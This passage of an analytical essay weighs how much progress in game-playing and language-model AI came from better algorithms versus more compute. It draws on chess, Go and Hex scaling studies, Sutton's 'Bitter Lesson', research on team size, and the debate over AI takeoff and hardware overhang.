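The only feature that all four share is the lack of a check that takes little compute. That can't by itself explain why large budgets came first, because Stratego lacks such a check too, and Ataraxos succeeded there on a modest budget. Without one, a program needs to learn a value function, and a small team can train that if it can generate enough games. Length isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Stratego games are also long.

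The other two features are better explanations. A slow simulator that outsiders can't rewrite explains the two video games fairly well, because generating experience costs money no matter how good the learning rule is. The need for human text explains mathematics, and it is the more serious obstacle, because the money has to be spent on the general model before anyone can tell whether it will lead to a single proved theorem.

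Go doesn't fit this pattern. It has a fast simulator, moderately short games and no need for text, and after AlphaZero it didn't need human games either. A small team could probably have built something like AlphaGo a few years later. Protein structure doesn't fit well either, since AlphaFold 2 needed neither a simulator nor human text. In both fields, DeepMind put a strong group on the problem just as the methods and data became good enough, and its money may mostly have brought the results sooner.

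## How much came from ideas and how much from compute

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five combined new methods with more compute than earlier programs had used, so their results alone can't show which mattered more. Researchers have three main ways to separate the two:

- Keep compute fixed and change the method. David Wu did this with KataGo, which became 190 Elo points weaker when he stopped training it to predict ownership and score.
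- Keep the method fixed and change the compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for the board game Hex and found that ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points.
- Collect the results of many past programs and estimate statistically how performance rose with compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this for chess and found 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase.

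Experiments give clearer answers than statistical analysis, but few people can afford to rerun a project like AlphaGo. Researchers can instead analyze decades of existing results statistically, though the programs behind them differed in many ways at once.

### Compute and performance in five fields

Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. They added the US weather agency's temperature forecasts, protein structure predictions from the CASP contest, and exploratory offshore wells drilled by the oil company BP. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

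| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | About 0.3°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's wells | 33 | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% |

Performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so steady progress needs exponential growth in compute. In chess, each gain of 242 Elo points takes ten times the compute, so three such gains take a thousand times as much.

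The percentages show how closely performance followed compute. Thompson and colleagues also treat them as compute's contribution, which leaves 12% in chess for better algorithms that didn't depend on more compute. But they acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use faster machines, which is a large concession because designing such changes is much of what programmers do.

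Two of the five results rest on very little data. Of about 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to estimate compute, and two of those describe versions of AlphaFold. The oil result covers one company because the data from three others were too sparse or unreliable.

### Why the regression can't settle it

Compute and methods improved together, and a regression on compute alone gives compute the credit for both. Suppose ten times the compute is worth *a* Elo points, better methods add *b* points a year, and compute grows steadily by *g* factors of ten a year. The regression then finds that a tenfold increase is worth

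$$a + \frac{b}{g}$$

In Go, *g* was about 0.29, meaning compute nearly doubled every year. If ten times the compute was worth only 100 points and better methods added 42 points a year, the regression would give 100 + 42/0.29, or about 245, almost exactly the published 246. The data would look much the same if all the improvement had come from compute.

The chess figure has the same problem. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 270 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the published 242, without comparing any program with the computer it ran on. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found mostly regular progress between 1984 and 2018, so anything else that grew steadily over those years would also have correlated with Elo.

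A common remedy is to compare changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the chess estimate fell to 93 points (standard error 55) and was no longer statistically significant. The Go estimate held up much better, at 209 points. They note that this test is demanding because programmers need time to take advantage of new hardware.

Their main defence is that engineers in these fields had already tested the effect of compute directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical improvement came from compute.

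A better regression includes programs from the same year that used very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred image-recognition models to estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 25 months.

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to divide the credit between ideas and compute, because some gains need both. Suppose a new method and a faster computer would each add 100 Elo points to an old program on their own, but together they add 400. The extra 200 points depend on having both. Epoch AI's study used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. In this example, the method and the computer would each get credit for 200 points. That division is fair, but a team with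 only one of them would gain only 100.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more compute. One would run a modern program on an old computer, which would show how much better the methods have become on old hardware. The other would run an old program on a modern computer, which would also show how much newer methods depend on faster machines.

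In an amateur experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slowed-down copies of itself. The results suggested that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips to beat him in 1997.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the comparison after directly measuring how many positions the program examined per second on old processors, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level on ordinary home computers until about 2006, so better methods were equivalent to roughly ten years of progress.

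The experiment also showed how much the value of compute varies. In each row of the table, Stockfish 8 has an eighth of the compute it had in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

The same eightfold cut in compute takes away 13 times as many points at the bottom of the range as at the top. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 points is therefore an average over very different conditions, and compute looks decisive or nearly irrelevant depending on where the measurement starts.

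Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times the compute to play equally well. Good home processors had become only about eight times as fast in those years, which would have closed 30–50% of the gap in playing strength. Better software accounted for the other 50–70%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split could be different at tournament speed.

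Older programs gain even less from modern machines. In the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) described a match between Fruit 2.1, from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish. Fruit had a thousand times the thinking time and still lost heavily. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the extra time should have been worth over 700 points.

The chess engine Fruit was itself a small-team success. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, one graduate student wrote it alone in under two years, and another wrote its rival Zappa just as quickly. Fruit's creator released the code, which helped later programmers.

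These tests still don't completely separate ideas from compute. Stockfish's developers try out changes by playing thousands of fast games, so finding the better methods took a lot of compute. A test on a 1997 computer counts only the compute used during play.

### Training compute and playing compute in Hex

Players of Hex take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Andy Jones chose the game because the board can be any size and the rules are simple enough to simulate quickly on a GPU. Working alone, Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. This took about 500 GPU-hours, plus 100 for test matches. At $2 an hour, all 600 hours would cost $1,200, though the gaming GPUs Jones used normally rent for less.

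For most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Below a certain amount of compute, the programs learned almost nothing. Adding one to the board's width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

Jones also varied how many positions the trained programs searched before each move. On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times the training could play as well with about a fifteenth of the search, so one that searched 20 positions could match a less trained one that searched 300. Jones had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thought the key difference was that search has to improve only one decision, while training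 has to improve decisions in every position that might come up.

The best balance between training and search depends on how often the program will play. A program built for one match can train less and search more, as Pluribus did in poker, while a program with a million users should do the opposite. The 15-to-10 ratio may not hold in other games, and Jones thought the smooth relationship between compute and strength might also be specific to Hex.

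Results on small boards predicted results on larger boards well, and the predictions improved with each board size added. At least in this game, then, a researcher with $1,200 can learn something about experiments that would cost far more.

### What is a 50-fold saving worth?

KataGo matched Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Thompson and colleagues' rate for Go gives a rough idea of what that saving is worth in playing strength:

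$$246 \times \log_{10} 50 \approx 418$$

A program that used KataGo's methods and all of ELF's compute might be about 420 Elo points stronger than ELF, enough for an expected score of 92% against it.

This calculation makes three doubtful assumptions. It treats the rate as constant, but in Hippke's chess tests a 50-fold cut lowered ratings by about 250 points at the highest speeds and 1,100 at the lowest. It also applies a rate based on the computers that programs ran on during play, while KataGo saved compute in training. Jones's rate for training compute in Hex would give about 850 points. Finally, the calculation assumes that the 246 points came from compute alone, though some probably came from better methods.

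The calculation therefore shows only that a 50-fold saving is large. Ataraxos's cost advantage in Stratego, at least 200 to 1, can't be converted the same way because it is a ratio of dollars and partly reflects cheaper chips.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The best-known argument for compute, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), starts from its falling price. Sutton argues that researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they try to improve programs by building in human knowledge of the task. This works for a while. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge make poor use of it, while general methods, above all search and learning, keep improving. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

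Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, notes that the opening of Sutton's essay doesn't say what general methods are supposed to be better than. Sutton is comparing them with hand-built knowledge, not comparing compute with ideas, since temporal-difference learning, his own invention, is an idea. He never gave a figure for how much clever algorithms help, but Hippke takes the essay to mean a factor of two or less, which the chess tests clearly refute.

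The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that people had simply moved their knowledge elsewhere. The convolutional networks that transformed image recognition work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also chose and labelled the training images. Brooks added that the price of computing was falling more slowly than before.

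The game programs provide some evidence for both ideas and compute. Straka and colleagues no longer needed human games or hand-designed rewards in Generals.io once they had a faster simulator. But KataGo's Go-specific techniques made it about 2.6 times as efficient, and Chinook's hand-tuned value function beat the automatic alternatives of its day. Sutton can reply that general methods win "ultimately", which is hard to disprove because his essay sets no date, but a small team that wants to be first needs to know what works now.

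The balance between ideas and compute may change from one period to the next. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who recalled that in about 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, the use for a bigger computer was obvious. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

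### Do better methods help small developers as much?

A better method may be worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. Suppose a language model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−α) with an old design and *C*^(−β) with a new one, where *C* is the training compute. The saving from the new design then grows in proportion to

$$C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, the exponent is one-third, so a developer with a thousand times the compute gets ten times the saving. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same for every developer.

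*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, tested this. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But at small scale, all the changes tested made them only 7.9 times as efficient together. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the changes overlapped a great deal. KataGo's combined factor of 9.1 may be too high for the same reason.

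The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, grew with compute. Gundlach's team extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and a better balance between network size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

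On these figures, large developers benefited far more than small groups from the same published ideas. A small group could also invent an important method without learning that it was important, because the advantage might not appear in any experiment the group could afford.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that the most important advances tended to depend on compute. These compute-dependent advances either did nothing for a small test model or made it slightly worse. Other advances helped at every size.

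The main weakness of Gundlach's study is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs they are meant to explain. Direct evidence from large models is scarce, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to test whether progress depended on scale.

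Better data may explain much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

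This is better news for small groups, since anyone can download the improved text collections. But careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text. The experiment also underestimates the value of model research, because much of that research aimed to stop very large training runs from failing. That benefit can't be measured in small runs, which don't have those failures.

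### The projects nobody remembers

TD-Gammon, Chinook and KataGo are well known because they worked. Suppose 1,000 small teams each have a 1% chance of a breakthrough and ten large teams each have a 50% chance. On average, the small teams produce ten breakthroughs and the large teams five. Small teams would account for two-thirds of a list of breakthroughs, even though each large team was 50 times as likely to succeed.

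One clear case of a small team making fast progress is enough to refute the claim that fast progress requires a large team, however many other small teams failed. But a list of successes can't show how often small teams succeed, or whether a funder should prefer ten of them to one large laboratory. Coding Horror says that outsiders who crush the field are common in AI, but its examples, Fruit and Zappa, are both successes, and it leaves out the graduate students whose programs finished last.

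Some failures left a record, including the early attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess and Go, and the small StarCraft II projects that never got past the built-in opponents. Large companies can also drop failed projects without publishing anything, so the missing cases don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

Another bias is that small teams pick problems they can afford, such as games that are easy to simulate, so we can infer little about Dota 2 from their success. A commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly objected that people study chess because it has a long record of steady progress, which makes it a poor guide to problems solved by one breakthrough.

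Contests provide a fairer sample because their results include the losers. In the 2018 protein contest, DeepMind's small team beat a far larger number of academics. That is one contest with one winner, but the number of people who tried and lost is roughly known.

### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied a far larger sample in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure of disruption asks whether later work cites a paper instead of the older work it built on, or together with it:

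$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *n*ⱼ the number that cite both it and its sources, and *n*ₖ the number that cite only its sources. If these are 50, 20 and 30, *D* is 0.3. A score near 1 means the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score means it mostly added to that work.

Smaller teams had higher scores on average, and the difference was greater among the most influential papers. The difference also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it didn't arise only because more original scientists prefer small groups.

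Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later argued that the measure is biased. Papers now have longer reference lists, so later work is more likely to also cite one of a paper's sources, which lowers *D* even if the paper is just as original. Teams grew larger over the same decades, so the effects of team size and longer reference lists are hard to separate, as are those of compute and methods in Go. In their own analysis, the link between small teams and disruption was very weak, and it reversed for teams of eight or more.

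Even if the original finding is right, it applies to published work and is based on the number of authors, not on compute. It also doesn't fit the Go programs well, because DeepMind's large team replaced the older approach with AlphaZero, and Wu, working alone, refined AlphaZero.

### What writers on AI takeoff have concluded

In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fairly simple program had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge within days, without combining many separate skills. The economist Robin Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that each worked on a limited range of problems, and that one more was little evidence of how many a general intelligence would need.

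In a report published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace examined the rate of progress in six areas, one of which was chess and Go programs. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* explains that the report was meant to inform the debate about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

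The chess tests led Hippke to warn that if the first human-level AI uses inefficient methods, a later improvement could let it run on far more existing computers. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Hippke also noted that neural networks can need more memory than old machines have, which limits this effect.

The current debate is over whether AI researchers could speed up AI research without more computers. In the usual model, doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, because each improvement makes a larger one possible, and slows down if *r* is less than 1.

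Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, thinks many of them are too low because they assume too slow a rate of software progress. But if the gains came mostly from using the same few ideas with more compute, research effort deserves less credit and *r* should be smaller. After the review, Ho considered an explosion less likely than before, but still put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

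Progress from better data could avoid part of this limit. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could test many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results.
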